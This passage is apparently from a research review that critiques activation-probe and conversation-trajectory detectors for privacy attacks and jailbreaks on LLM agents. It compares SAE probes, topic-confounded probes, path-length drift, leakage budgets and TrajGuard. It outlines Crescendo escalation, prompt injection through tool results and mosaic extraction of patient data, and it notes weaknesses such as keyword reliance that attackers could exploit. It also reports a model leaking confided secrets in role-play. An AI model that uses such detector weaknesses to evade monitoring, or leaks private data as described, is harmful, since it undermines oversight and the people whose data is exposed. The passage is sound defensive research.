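Because the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of the feature directions in this formula, $w_{\text{SAE}}$ equals the average rebuilt activation of the adversarial prompts minus that of the benign ones. If the SAE rebuilt activations perfectly, $w_{\text{SAE}}$ would be the difference between the two groups' average activations, which can be computed without an SAE. That difference is a known type of probe, but Das and Fioretto don't include it as a baseline. Their comparison therefore can't show how much of any gap comes from the SAE and how much comes from using averages instead of logistic regression.

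Das and Fioretto trained SAEs on layers 14 to 27 of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, with four times as many features as the activation has entries. On the insurance set, the best SAE direction, at layer 21, reached a test accuracy of 99.58%. On average across layers, the SAE directions were less accurate than the linear probes, whose accuracy ranged from 90% to 100%.

The layer-21 direction reportedly missed no attacks and had a false positive rate of 0.0054%, but these figures are inconsistent with its accuracy of 99.58%. If the insurance test set contains 4,800 items, half of them benign, that accuracy means about 20 errors. If all of them are false positives, the false positive rate is about 0.8%. A rate of 0.0054% would be less than one message in the whole set. The difference from a perfect linear probe is small in any case, and all 20 errors could be copies of a single benign prompt with different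 files.

Training the SAEs took about four million times as much computation as fitting the linear probes. This ratio somewhat overstates the disadvantage, because one SAE can be used for many concepts and researchers have published trained SAEs for some models. Kantamneni and colleagues used published SAEs. But an operator who has labelled examples and wants only one detector has little reason to train an SAE.

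### Independent comparisons of SAEs and plain probes

The SAE in Das and Fioretto's comparison was probably not strong, because they trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that has little in common with insurance claims.

An SAE's high reconstruction score can also be misleading in this family of models. Delisle and Tan (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) found that one direction accounts for 99.9% of the variance in Qwen 2.5 7B's activations at a middle layer. An SAE can therefore look almost perfect by reproducing that direction and little else. Their SAEs, also four times as wide as the activation, explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. These SAEs used a different sparsity method from Das and Fioretto's, so the exact numbers may not apply to theirs.

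Smith and colleagues provide better evidence for plain probes, on a task close to this one. They labelled a prompt harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, even if a jailbreak got the model to comply. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The test set also had harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

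Linear probes were almost perfect on the new data. Logistic regression on about 20 SAE features worked on data like the training set but did clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes using the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals also did worse on the new data, which suggests that the SAEs had discarded useful information.

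Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent benefit from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) across 113 classification datasets. They used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, first from ordinary probes alone and then with SAE probes added. An SAE probe was chosen for 14 datasets, but average performance fell slightly when SAE probes were included. SAE probes also didn't help when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

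An SAE feature can be narrower than it looks. In one example, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations.

Some studies have found an advantage for SAE features. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) attributes the disagreement to differences in pooling, the choice of features, the classifier and the strength of the baseline. The baseline clearly mattered in experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues. When they pooled SAE features over all tokens and compared them with ordinary last-token probes, the SAE probes did better on 19.6% of 60 datasets. This fell to 8.7% when they also allowed the ordinary probes to pool over tokens.

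In a discussion of the DeepMind results, interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such tests are a poor way to judge SAEs. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers. He also doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability if people use it only to classify. His objection is a good reason not to dismiss SAEs in general, but it doesn't affect the choice of a privacy filter, which only has to classify.

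SAEs might still be useful for checking the training data. Smith and colleagues used them to find that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed these differences before running their comparison. Das and Fioretto could check their malicious and benign prompts the same way, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes can also reveal such problems.

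## Whether the probe detects intent, topic, wording or permission

The malicious and benign messages in the insurance set differ in several ways, so a probe could separate them perfectly without detecting what its designers meant it to detect. The table lists four properties the probe might be detecting and, for each, a message it would then misclassify.

| What the probe might respond to | A message it would get wrong |
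|---|---|
| Wording: particular words or phrases | The insurance agent asks "What did her mum die of?" and the probe misses it, because the usual words are absent |
| Topic: the family history comes up at all | The insurance agent writes "Please leave the family history out of this" and the probe flags it |
| Request: somebody asks for the family history | The treating doctor asks for it and the probe flags it |
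| Permission: the directive forbids the item to this user | None, as long as the directive is right |

Das and Fioretto define privacy-violating intent in terms of the directive, so their probe should respond to whether a disclosure is permitted. A probe that responds to the topic or the request would still catch attacks, but it would also flag permitted disclosures, which would be a serious problem for a hospital whose doctors use the same agent.

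Well-chosen benign messages can reveal some cases where a probe detects topic, wording or permission instead of intent. He et al., for example, tested their probes on harmless prompts full of biological terms. The benign prompts in the insurance set ask for permitted attributes or are unrelated to the task, so they don't show how the probe handles an honest message that mentions a forbidden item.

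### Comparing the privacy direction with other directions

The probe might detect malice in general. To test this, Das and Fioretto trained a harmfulness probe on 2,000 attacks and 2,000 benign prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, and ran it on the insurance messages in GPT-OSS 20B. Its accuracy never exceeded 65% and was close to chance at several layers, especially late ones. The scores of malicious and benign messages were practically indistinguishable, so moving the threshold would not have helped much. This isn't very surprising, because asking whether a patient's mother had heart disease is not harmful in the way that most jailbreak requests are.

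They also compared the direction of the insurance probe with that of the scheduling probe, using Qwen 2.5 32B. The measure was cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w,w')=\frac{w\cdot w'}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert w'\rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the two probes, averaged over all layers, was 0. Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014 or −0.014, so the two probes are about as similar as random directions. Das and Fioretto conclude that privacy probes need to be specific to their context.

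A less favorable reading is that the probes detect topic. Two topic detectors would have unrelated directions, because a question about hereditary disease has little in common with a question about Tuesday's meetings. In both scenarios, though, the attacks involve a user who wants something the instructions forbid, so probes that detected this should have overlapping directions.

However, the cosine is only modest evidence for either reading. Logistic regression uses whatever features separate the classes in its training set, so two probes can share a signal and still be nearly at right angles. For example, probes with weights (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a cosine of 0.04, although both use the first entry equally. Running the insurance probe on the scheduling messages would be a more direct test. It would also help to know the cosine between two probes trained on different halves of the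 insurance prompts, because if that were low too, a cosine of 0 between scenarios would mean little.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of transfer test on a similar detector, which scores whether a text complies with a written rule. They computed the detector's direction from several data sources and tested it on a source they had left out. AUROC averaged 0.728 over eleven tests. When they left out all the safety data or all the compliance data, AUROC fell to roughly chance (0.55 and 0.48). These results support Das and Fioretto's view that a general harm probe can't replace one trained on the relevant rules, but they also suggest that related contexts can share some signal.

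### Building the probe out of topic detectors

The most revealing of Das and Fioretto's experiments starts with a separate probe for each sensitive attribute. They trained each one to distinguish prompts that ask for the attribute from general prompts that don't refer to it. They then added the probes together, with weights that sum to 1:

$$w_{\text{combined}}=\sum_k \lambda_k w_k,\qquad \sum_k\lambda_k=1$$

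On the insurance set, this combination was more than 93.5% accurate at most layers from 47 to 64, with a maximum of 98.18% at layer 47.

The training data for the attribute probes contains no information about who is allowed to have which information. Permission affects only the researchers' choice of which attributes to include. The data may not even distinguish asking for an attribute from mentioning it, since the contrasting prompts don't mention the attribute at all. So a detector for a few topics gets within about two percentage points of a perfect score. Das and Fioretto themselves suggest that the original probe's direction arises largely from a combination of attribute directions, although this score doesn't prove that the original probe works as a topic detector.

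An operator may need the activations to show only what the user is asking about. Das and Fioretto propose assembling filters for each context from ready-made attribute probes. A hospital could go further and keep the probes separate. When the family-history probe fired, ordinary software would check whether the user's role allows access to that information, and would let a doctor's request through. This design still depends on knowing the user's role, and it could flag people who merely mention a forbidden item.

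### A test that crosses roles with items

The insurance set contains only insurance agents, and the scheduling set contains only interviewers. With the role fixed, the directive reduces to a list of forbidden attributes, so a probe can fit either set without learning anything about roles.

The PrivacyLens vignettes describe many different situations, but a probe could classify every item correctly without using them, because a malicious prompt apparently keeps the same label in every vignette.

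The decisive test would use requests for the same item on behalf of a permitted recipient and a forbidden one. With only one item, a probe could pass by detecting the recipient's role, so the test needs at least two items and two roles. For example, a directive could allow the doctor to receive the family history but not the policy details, and the insurance agent to receive the policy details but not the family history.

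| | Family history | Policy details |
|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor | allowed | forbidden |
| Insurance agent | forbidden | allowed |

A detector that responds only to the item, or only to the role, is right half the time here.

The test also shows whether the model has done the work of combining the two. Suppose it hasn't, and the activation is simply a vector for the item plus a vector for the role. A linear probe's score is then also a sum of an item part and a role part, which means that

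$$s(\text{doctor, policy})+s(\text{insurer, history})=s(\text{doctor, history})+s(\text{insurer, policy})$$

Suppose a probe's score is the sum of one number for the role and one for the item. The two forbidden requests together contain each role once and each item once, and so do the two allowed requests, so both pairs have the same total score. To flag both forbidden requests and neither allowed one, the probe would need the forbidden pair to total at least twice the threshold and the allowed pair to total less than that. Since the totals are equal, the probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. Accuracy well above 75% on new messages would therefore be good evidence that the activation contains something that depends on the combination of role and item, which is what permission means here.

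An easier version of the test keeps the existing messages but changes the directive in the agent's instructions to allow the family history and forbid the policy details. The correct labels for those requests would then flip. If the probe's scores hardly changed, the probe would not be using the directive. Das and Fioretto report neither test.

Sadhu and colleagues tested whether detectors of rule violations depend on the rules they are given. In one example, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company has kept it for 400. A guard model correctly flags this, but it also flags the case when the rule is missing or replaced by an unrelated one. Across all the guard models and activation probes they tested, deleting, shuffling or replacing the rules left accuracy unchanged, which they call rule blindness.

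Some of these guard models never receive the rule, so their failure is expected. More worryingly, a guard that does receive it cited the position of the governing clause correctly 91% to 95% of the time, yet its verdicts barely changed when the researchers swapped the clause for a permissive one. Sadhu and colleagues then built a benchmark that crosses two rules with two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the label. The fast detectors also failed on this benchmark. Only models that reasoned through the case step by step in writing before answering avoided the problem.

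This is the closest published evidence on the missing privacy test, and it makes it fairly likely that the insurance probe would flag the doctor too. It isn't conclusive, because the study's probe used a simple difference of averages from about ten labelled pairs per source, and most of the experiments read the activations of a model with only one billion parameters. A model with 32 billion parameters may combine the rule and the request more fully before the last token.

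### When the recipient does change

Wang and colleagues come closer to testing permission, because their 500 matched pairs keep the person and the information the same but change the recipient and the transmission principle. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression with a specialist to plan treatment in one version and with friends at a dinner party in the other. Both versions have the same topic, so a topic detector could not tell them apart.

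The probe might still separate the pairs by recipient, learning that specialists are acceptable and dinner guests aren't, whatever the information. It could also learn stock phrases, since templates produced all the pairs and the dinner-party example ends with "for casual conversation". Near-perfect accuracy on the templates is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects norms. The transfer to ConfAIde is much better evidence, because those scenarios don't come from the templates. AUROC on ConfAIde rose steadily through the layers, from 0.56 to 0.84.

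Wang and colleagues' signal carries over to unfamiliar situations, which seems to conflict with Das and Fioretto's finding that the signal is specific to one context. The results probably differ because of how Wang and colleagues prompt the model. They add a question about whether the practice is acceptable from a privacy standpoint, end the text just where the answer should begin, and read the activation at that point. The model is then about to write something like "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and the same words apply whatever the topic. Das and Fioretto read the activations without asking the model to judge anything.

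How the pairs vary may also explain why the direction of greatest variation did worse than guessing on ConfAIde. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to each pair changing two parameters at once, which mixes the two in a single direction.

They therefore studied information type, recipient and transmission principle separately. For each parameter, they wrote 100 base contexts and filled in five values. For instance, the recipient of news about Jordan's chronic illness could be a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. They used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, to get a four-dimensional subspace for each parameter. A classifier identified a parameter's value perfectly in that parameter's own subspace. It was right 19% to 27% of the time in the other parameters' subspaces, compared with 20% for guessing.

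The perfect scores mean little because, as Wang and colleagues describe the procedure, they fitted each subspace on the same 500 examples they then classified, and a perfect fit is easy in so many dimensions. The low scores across parameters are more informative. They suggest that the directions that distinguish types of information are almost useless for distinguishing recipients, and vice versa.

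But the classifier only had to identify which of five phrases filled a slot, not judge whether the flow was proper. Separate encodings could even be a problem for a linear probe, because it could not pass the crossed test if the activation were only the sum of an item vector and a role vector.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the model acts on what it encodes. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 role-play scenarios, half of which called for keeping a secret. In one, a friend has confided an eating disorder and a colleague asks over lunch why the friend has looked unwell. The model leaked in 85 of the 200 scenarios (42.5%). If leaks could only occur in the 100 scenarios where sharing was wrong, the model leaked in 85% of those. The reported 57.5% of proper replies would then consist of 15 kept secrets and 100 legitimate disclosures, and the model would have shared the information almost every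 time, whether or not it should have.

A probe that reads the answer to an explicit privacy question may be detecting something that has little influence on the model in ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues tested whether the directions they found affect behaviour by adding them to the activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering. Adding all three parameters' directions cut Llama-3.1-8B's leaks on ConfAIde from 24.1% to 2.6%, but adding any one alone raised them to between 53.3% and 62.6%.

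The steering strength that reduced leaks also lowered the model's average helpfulness from 4.58 to 1.04, on a scale from 1 to 5, across 200 instructions unrelated to privacy. A model that can barely answer a question will also reveal little private information, so the experiment is weak evidence that these directions represent privacy norms.

### Taking away the revealing words

*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper on the ICML 2026 website, argues that probes for malicious intent are mostly sophisticated keyword counters. Removing highly predictive words from the prompts lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several language models.

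An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probe scores a random benign prompt higher than a random malicious one more than 90% of the time. If the probe had relied entirely on the removed words, its scores should now be close to random, with an AUROC near 0.5. Reversing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC above 0.90, so the activations still separate the two groups very well.

A classifier that only counts words can rank a malicious prompt above a benign one, then reverse the order when a keyword is deleted. If "steal" adds 6 to the score, "please" subtracts 2 and other words add 0, then "Please steal the password" scores 4 and "Reset the password" scores 0, so the malicious prompt correctly ranks higher. Without "steal", the malicious prompt scores −2 and ranks below the benign one. A probe's ranking could reverse in a similar way if attackers were more polite than honest users, or if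 deleting words disrupted malicious prompts more than benign ones.

A probe with reversed scores is worse than having no detector, so the result is a warning against relying on a few words. It is weaker evidence that the probe had learned nothing about intent, because deleting "steal" also removes most of what made the request malicious, and no reader could be expected to recover that from the remaining text.

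Prompts that use the same words but differ in intent make a fairer test. In the insurance case, one such pair is "Give me the mother's illness, not the policy number" and "Give me the policy number, not the mother's illness". A classifier that only counts words gives both the same score, although a reader can easily tell them apart. *The Illusion of Intent* reports further weaknesses in standard probes on such pairs. It also proposes training probes on them, which made the probes considerably more robust in a preliminary pilot.

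### Same topic, different request

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), a larger study of matched pairs, better explains where such probes go wrong. Schwarz assembled 450 pairs of requests, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, for example deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair.

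Schwarz trained the main probes on a separate set of 100 openly harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions. Each probe's direction was the difference between the two groups' average activations, and Schwarz set the threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests on similar data. Schwarz then applied the probes for five models, unchanged, to the main set of 70 pairs.

| | Broad data | 70 matched pairs |
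|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| Legitimate requests flagged | 0–1% | 69–99% |

In the worst cases, the probes blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. A good result on the broad data did not predict this, because the legitimate requests in that data came from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts meant to catch overcautious models.

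The probes retained some of the distinction, scoring the harmful request above its legitimate partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs. But a detector has to use one threshold for every topic. Suppose the harmful and legitimate requests about malware score 12 and 11, and those about fraud score 8 and 7. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also blocks the legitimate malware request. Choosing new thresholds on some of the pairs still left an average error rate of 23% to 33% on the others.

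Changing the classifier didn't help, because logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers trained on the same broad data had the opposite problem. They blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Changing the training data helped much more. In the three models Schwarz tested this way, classifiers trained on labelled matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs they had not seen. Classifiers trained on the set of 70 still reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets. The activations evidently contained the distinction already, but the probes had not learned to use it because they could classify the broad training data without it.

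It may not be necessary to train on matched pairs. Another probe, trained on about 3,000 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories, caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones, with thresholds set on separate data. This is a large improvement, but the false alarm rate is still far too high for most uses. Schwarz also changed the input format and the way of pooling tokens, so the improvement can't all be credited to the training data.

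It is still unclear whether the improved classifiers detect the request or its wording. A word-count model trained on the broad data did little better than chance on the 70 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.535 to 0.567. But after training on matched pairs, a word-count model also reached 0.955, so the pairs must contain words that predict the label, perhaps verbs such as "deploy" and "analyse". Relying on these words is somewhat reasonable, since a verb is often what makes a request harmful, but it leaves the detector open to an attacker who picks a different verb.

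There are other reasons for caution. The pairs are synthetic, and no second person checked the labels. A language model judge agreed with 94.2% of the labels on individual requests but rated only 72.1% of the pairs as similar in form. Under the criteria Schwarz set in advance, the failure was clear in three of the five models and the evidence was mixed in the other two.

Das and Fioretto's probe avoids the worst of this, because they trained it on the scenario in which they tested it and matched the style of the benign prompts. But they didn't vary the user's role or authorisation in the training data. Schwarz didn't either, so the success of matched training doesn't show that a probe can learn permission. The obvious next step is to retrain the probe on the insurance set with added examples of doctors asking for the family history and of requests that the doctors' own directive forbids.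 If the probe then classified new requests correctly, its direction could fairly be called a direction for privacy-violating intent. If it failed, an operator could still use attribute probes and check permission with a lookup table.

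## Detectors that use the whole conversation

To detect attacks spread over several turns, Das and Fioretto track a conversation's cumulative drift, a running sum of how far each turn moves the activation along the probe's direction. Their detector flags the conversation when this sum exceeds a threshold. Abdelnabi and colleagues had already used changes in activations in 2024 to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. They compared the model's activations before and after it processed the outside text, as Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. A characteristic shift suggested that the text had given the model a new task.

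*NeuroFilter* was therefore not the first detector to use changes in activations. It may have been the first to track them from one user turn to the next, or to apply them to privacy. This would fit Dong and colleagues' description of most earlier work on activations and prompt injection as limited to single turns or direct attacks.

A detector can also use the whole conversation without computing any changes, because the latest activation already draws on everything before it. Dong and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes on these activations from agents carrying out tasks over many turns. Just before the agent wrote its next output, the probe predicted whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction. In 16 held-out settings, where the tasks, the attack and the agent's instructions were all absent from the probe's training data, AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across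 eight models.

They chose the best layer using the same held-out data, so the scores are slightly inflated, but the split is still much stricter than the one Das and Fioretto describe. The task is easier in one respect, because the evidence is always in the latest tool result and the probe never has to piece together an attack spread over several turns.

### Path length

Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, measures how much the activation moves in total, whatever the direction. The detector takes the activation $v_t$ at the last token of each user turn, with the conversation so far as input, and adds up the lengths of the steps between them:

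$$C_t=\sum_{i=2}^{t}\lVert v_i-v_{i-1}\rVert$$

Suppose activations had two entries and went from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and back to (0, 0). Each step has length 5, so the path length is 10. Das and Fioretto's cumulative drift would be 0, because the two steps cancel out. (Kulkarni calls the path length "cumulative drift" as well, which is confusing.)

Kulkarni reasons that an attacker builds trust, then steers, then asks for something forbidden, and that each change of phase moves the activation to a new region. The activation should move less in an honest conversation. Besides path length, the detector uses four measures: the size of the latest step, the average step size, the change in step size since the previous turn, and the cosine similarity between the latest two activations.

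The main version appends these five numbers to the activation and feeds both to XGBoost, which here combines 300 small decision trees. The detector flags the conversation if the estimated probability of an attack exceeds 50% on any turn. A variant first compresses the activation to 128 numbers with a small network, which Kulkarni trained to place turns with the same label close together and turns with different labels far apart.

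On 797 generated conversations, with activations from Google's Gemma 3 27B, the trees caught 76.2% of attacks from the activation alone. Adding the five measures raised this to 93.8%, with a false positive rate of 3.5%. The measures are not enough by themselves. In Kulkarni's ablations, a detector that used only the five measures caught 87% to 93% of attacks but also flagged 57% to 74% of benign conversations.

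Kulkarni nevertheless concludes that detection depends on the movement and hardly at all on the content, based on an experiment that split the activation into 65,536 sparse autoencoder features. Removing the 1,000 most important lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, but the more than 64,000 remaining features could carry the same information. The false alarms without the activation seem like better evidence, and they suggest that content matters a lot.

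### How path length can stand in for the number of turns

*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) describes a detector that doesn't need the agent's activations, so it also works with agents whose internals are inaccessible. It represents each message by a text embedding, a vector computed from the words by a separate model or a word-weighting formula. It then measures features of the path through these vectors, such as its length, its net displacement and how long it keeps going in the same direction. Ozmen and Majumdar encountered the problem that path length can never decrease as a conversation continues, so it partly reflects the number of turns.

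Ozmen and Majumdar's data came from 7,525 runs of Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions, escalates gradually and backtracks when the target refuses. Their classifiers predicted whether an attack would succeed with an AUROC of 0.991. This high score was almost entirely an effect of conversation length, because successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. Removing the number of turns from the inputs didn't change the AUROC, because path length supplied the same information.

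They then kept only the first six turns of each conversation that was long enough, which left 2,926 conversations. AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700. Even these scores may be too high, since an attack that succeeded on turn six would still have its successful ending in the data. The experiment provides modest evidence that the path's shape can separate successful attacks from failed ones. Because it included no benign conversations, it provides no evidence that the shape can separate an attacker from an honest user.

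This casts some doubt on Kulkarni's results. Kulkarni removed the turn number from the detector to avoid a length effect, and detection improved slightly, but the detector still used path length. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without equalising conversation length, which would be very useful here. Das and Fioretto's insurance conversations avoid the problem because attacks and benign conversations all last 20 turns.

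Kulkarni's tests on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between the public and various chatbots, also suggest that total movement becomes less informative as conversations get longer. The detectors caught 53% to 58% of attacks in conversations of up to ten turns, but only 31% to 42% in conversations of more than twenty. Kulkarni's explanation is that total movement is also large in long benign conversations.

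### One detector, three sources of conversations

A detector trained only on the generated conversations flagged 99.1% of the benign conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kulkarni therefore added 1,200 real conversations to the training data, along with 300 attacks from SafeDialBench, a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks. Across four models, the retrained detectors caught 85% to 89% of attacks in a mixed test set, with reported false positive rates of 2% to 4%. The detector for Qwen 2.5 32B, the model Das and Fioretto also use, performed best, but its results vary widely by source.

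| Source of the test conversations | Attacks caught | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 95.5% | 2.0% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 55.3% | 5.4% |
| SafeDialBench | 100% | no benign conversations |

The test set contains 200 generated and 634 real benign conversations, so these rates imply a combined false positive rate of about 4.6%, but Kulkarni reports 2.4%. The detection rates combine to about the reported 89.4%, so only the false positive rate is inconsistent.

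The perfect score on SafeDialBench is also less impressive than it looks, because every conversation from that source is an attack and a classifier can get them all right by recognising the source's style. When Kulkarni left SafeDialBench out of training, detection on it fell from about 100% to 0%. A detector that had learned what multi-turn attacks have in common should have caught at least some of the attacks in SafeDialBench. The 55.3% on real conversations is probably the best guide to how the detector would do in practice, but even that result required training data from the same collection.

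### Labelling turns instead of conversations

Kulkarni's most useful finding for a privacy detector may be about the labels, which mark each turn in the generated conversations as benign, pivoting or adversarial. Pivoting means the user is steering towards something forbidden but hasn't asked for it. In one example, the user asks which security practices to prioritise, then how monitoring tools notice suspicious activity, and then how somebody might avoid triggering them.

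With these labels, detectors caught 96% to 98% of the generated attacks and flagged 0.5% to 2% of benign conversations. When Kulkarni instead gave every turn the label of its conversation, the detectors caught all the attacks but flagged 50% to 59% of benign conversations.

In the generated attacks, the first openly adversarial turn comes 81% of the way through on average. In an attack with ten user turns, about eight turns come before it, and a conversation-level label marks all of them as adversarial. Many are questions an honest user could ask, so the classifier learns to flag honest questions. Because one flagged turn is enough to flag a conversation, a single mistake of this kind flags an honest user's whole conversation.

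Kulkarni's claim that the pivoting label is essential is less well supported, because the experiment switched from conversation labels to turn labels and from two classes to three at the same time. A detector trained on turns labelled only benign or adversarial might have had equally few false alarms. The pivoting label does give a detector something to detect before the forbidden request.

Pivoting is also hard to label consistently. When three other language models relabelled 50 of the conversations, their chance-corrected agreement with the original labels was 0.66 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. They matched the original label on 65% to 86% of the pivoting turns and 82% to 88% of the benign ones.

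Das and Fioretto also label whole conversations, including any ordinary questions an attacker asks first, so their probes could have the same weakness. Das and Fioretto could test labeling each turn separately without much extra work, using the plan that CMPL's attacker makes before each message.

### A running budget for leaked information

A detector can track how much the agent has revealed instead of inferring what the user wants. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) use both approaches for credentials such as passwords and access keys. Their agent's input contains the credentials and outside text, which may include an injected instruction to reveal them.

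Their activation detector runs before the agent writes anything. It reads the activations at the end of the input, because the password comes before the malicious request and the activations at the password can't depend on later text. For each of roughly the last eight layers, it calculates how far the activation lies from the average for benign prompts, scaling each entry by its normal variation. A small neural network converts these distances into a score.

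On single messages to Qwen 2.5 7B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.998 and a false positive rate of 1.5%. On a broader mix of public benchmarks, it caught 88% of attacks at the same false positive rate. Chauhan and Revankar warn that these are controlled tests in which they knew where the credentials were. The method may also have trouble with unusual but honest requests, because a distance shows that an activation is unusual but not in which direction it differs.

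The history comes in through a separate component, which reads the agent's replies instead of its activations. After each reply, a trained model compares the real secret with 16 decoys and estimates how well each one fits what the agent wrote. If the real secret gets a share $p$ of the total, the reply's leakage score in bits is

$$\hat I_t=\log_2(17p)$$

If a reply reveals nothing, the real secret gets about the same share as any decoy, 1/17, and the score is 0. If the real secret's share is one half, the score is about 3.1 bits. The maximum is 4.09 bits, when the reply fits only the real secret. The system adds up these scores over the conversation and blocks the reply that brings the total to the budget, which was 10 bits in the main test.

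The test used 50 generated conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract a little of the secret. The budget caught 90% of the conversations, typically around turn 9. Llama Guard, judging one turn at a time, caught 12%. The 95% confidence interval for the budget's detection rate is about 78% to 97%, so its advantage is real for attacks of this kind. Chauhan and Revankar report no false blocks, but every conversation in the set apparently contained leakage attempts, so it's unclear how often the budget would interrupt a conversation without any.

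The budget is deliberately slow to trigger. No reply can score more than 4.09 bits, so it takes at least three replies to use up 10 bits, and the budget misses an agent that reveals a whole password in one reply. Chauhan and Revankar rely on their other detectors for that case. They also found that the budget missed short conversations in which the leaks came early. A user who starts a new conversation gets a new budget unless the operator carries the total over.

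A leakage budget is attractive against mosaic attacks on a patient's file because it limits the total information leaked, however harmless each question looks. But the budget would have to be much smaller than one for a password. A password of 16 random hexadecimal digits contains 64 bits, so a 10-bit budget stops the leak long before the whole password is revealed. Whether a patient has ever had depression is a yes-or-no fact, which contains at most one bit. A budget small enough to protect it would need a much more precise estimate of leakage than this method provides. Chauhan and Revankar say that their score doesn't guarantee an upper limit on what the agent has leaked.

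### Drift within a single answer

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows the activations while the agent writes its answer, so its "trajectory" runs from token to token within one reply. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker can disguise a request, but that the model has to produce the harmful content openly to comply.

For TrajGuard, Liu and colleagues locate a benign and a harmful region in each of eight layers of the model, using its activations on 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. For every new token, the detector subtracts the activation's distance to the harmful region from its distance to the benign one, so the difference rises as the activations move towards the harmful region. It averages these differences over the last eight tokens and across the layers, then smooths the average again. If the smoothed score stays above a threshold for three tokens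 in a row, the system pauses generation and prompts the same language model to check whether the request and partial answer are harmful. If the model classifies them as safe, the score resets and generation continues.

Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard against 12 kinds of jailbreak on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. The attacks succeeded 52% to 75% of the time on average without a defence, depending on the model, and 2% to 10% of the time with TrajGuard.

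The second check greatly reduces false positives. In a comparison on benign prompts, the false positive rate rose by 18.4 percentage points without the check and by 1 point with it. In a separate test on harmless prompts chosen to look sensitive, the full system raised the rate by 1.5 points, from a base of 37% with no defence. Drift in the activations is therefore a reasonable trigger for closer inspection but a poor basis for blocking on its own.

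TrajGuard would have difficulty protecting a medical file. It usually stopped attacks after about 18 to 33 tokens, which is early in a set of dangerous instructions, but "The patient's mother died of heart disease" reveals private information in about ten. The operator would therefore have to hold back the start of every answer until the detector had processed enough of it. TrajGuard would also need new training examples to define its harmful region, because whether a sentence about a diagnosis is harmful depends on who receives it.

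### The latest message or the full history

Two recent tests, neither of which uses activations, gave conflicting results on whether a detector does better with the full history than with the latest message alone.

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, train a sentence encoder (a small separate model that turns text into a vector) to separate harmful from benign text. They cluster the vectors of each class and use each cluster's centre as a "prototype". The detector flags a new text if its vector is sufficiently close to a harmful prototype compared with the nearest benign one. They tested it on conversations in which attackers replace words using a cipher and spread their instructions over several turns, and they counted a conversation as flagged if the detector flagged any turn.

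| Text scored at each turn | Harmful conversations missed | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Latest user message | 6.3% | 51.2% |
| All user messages so far | 4.2% | 22.0% |

The history helps considerably here, mostly by preventing false alarms. However, Qiu and Li chose the threshold using complete prompts, which are much more like an accumulated history than a single message, so some of the gap may come from a threshold that doesn't suit short texts.

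In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) found the reverse with GradSafe, which uses a different internal signal. GradSafe pairs the user's text with an agreeable reply such as "Sure" and computes the gradient, the change to the model's weights that would make this reply more likely. Unsafe requests tend to produce similar gradients, so the score is the cosine similarity with a reference gradient from known unsafe prompts. Sheta and colleagues applied GradSafe to groups of consecutive user messages and took the highest score in the conversation.

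The attack data were 537 jailbreaks written by people and 149 successful Crescendo attacks. The benign data were 2,000 real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection, matched in length to the human-written attacks. The table gives AUROC.

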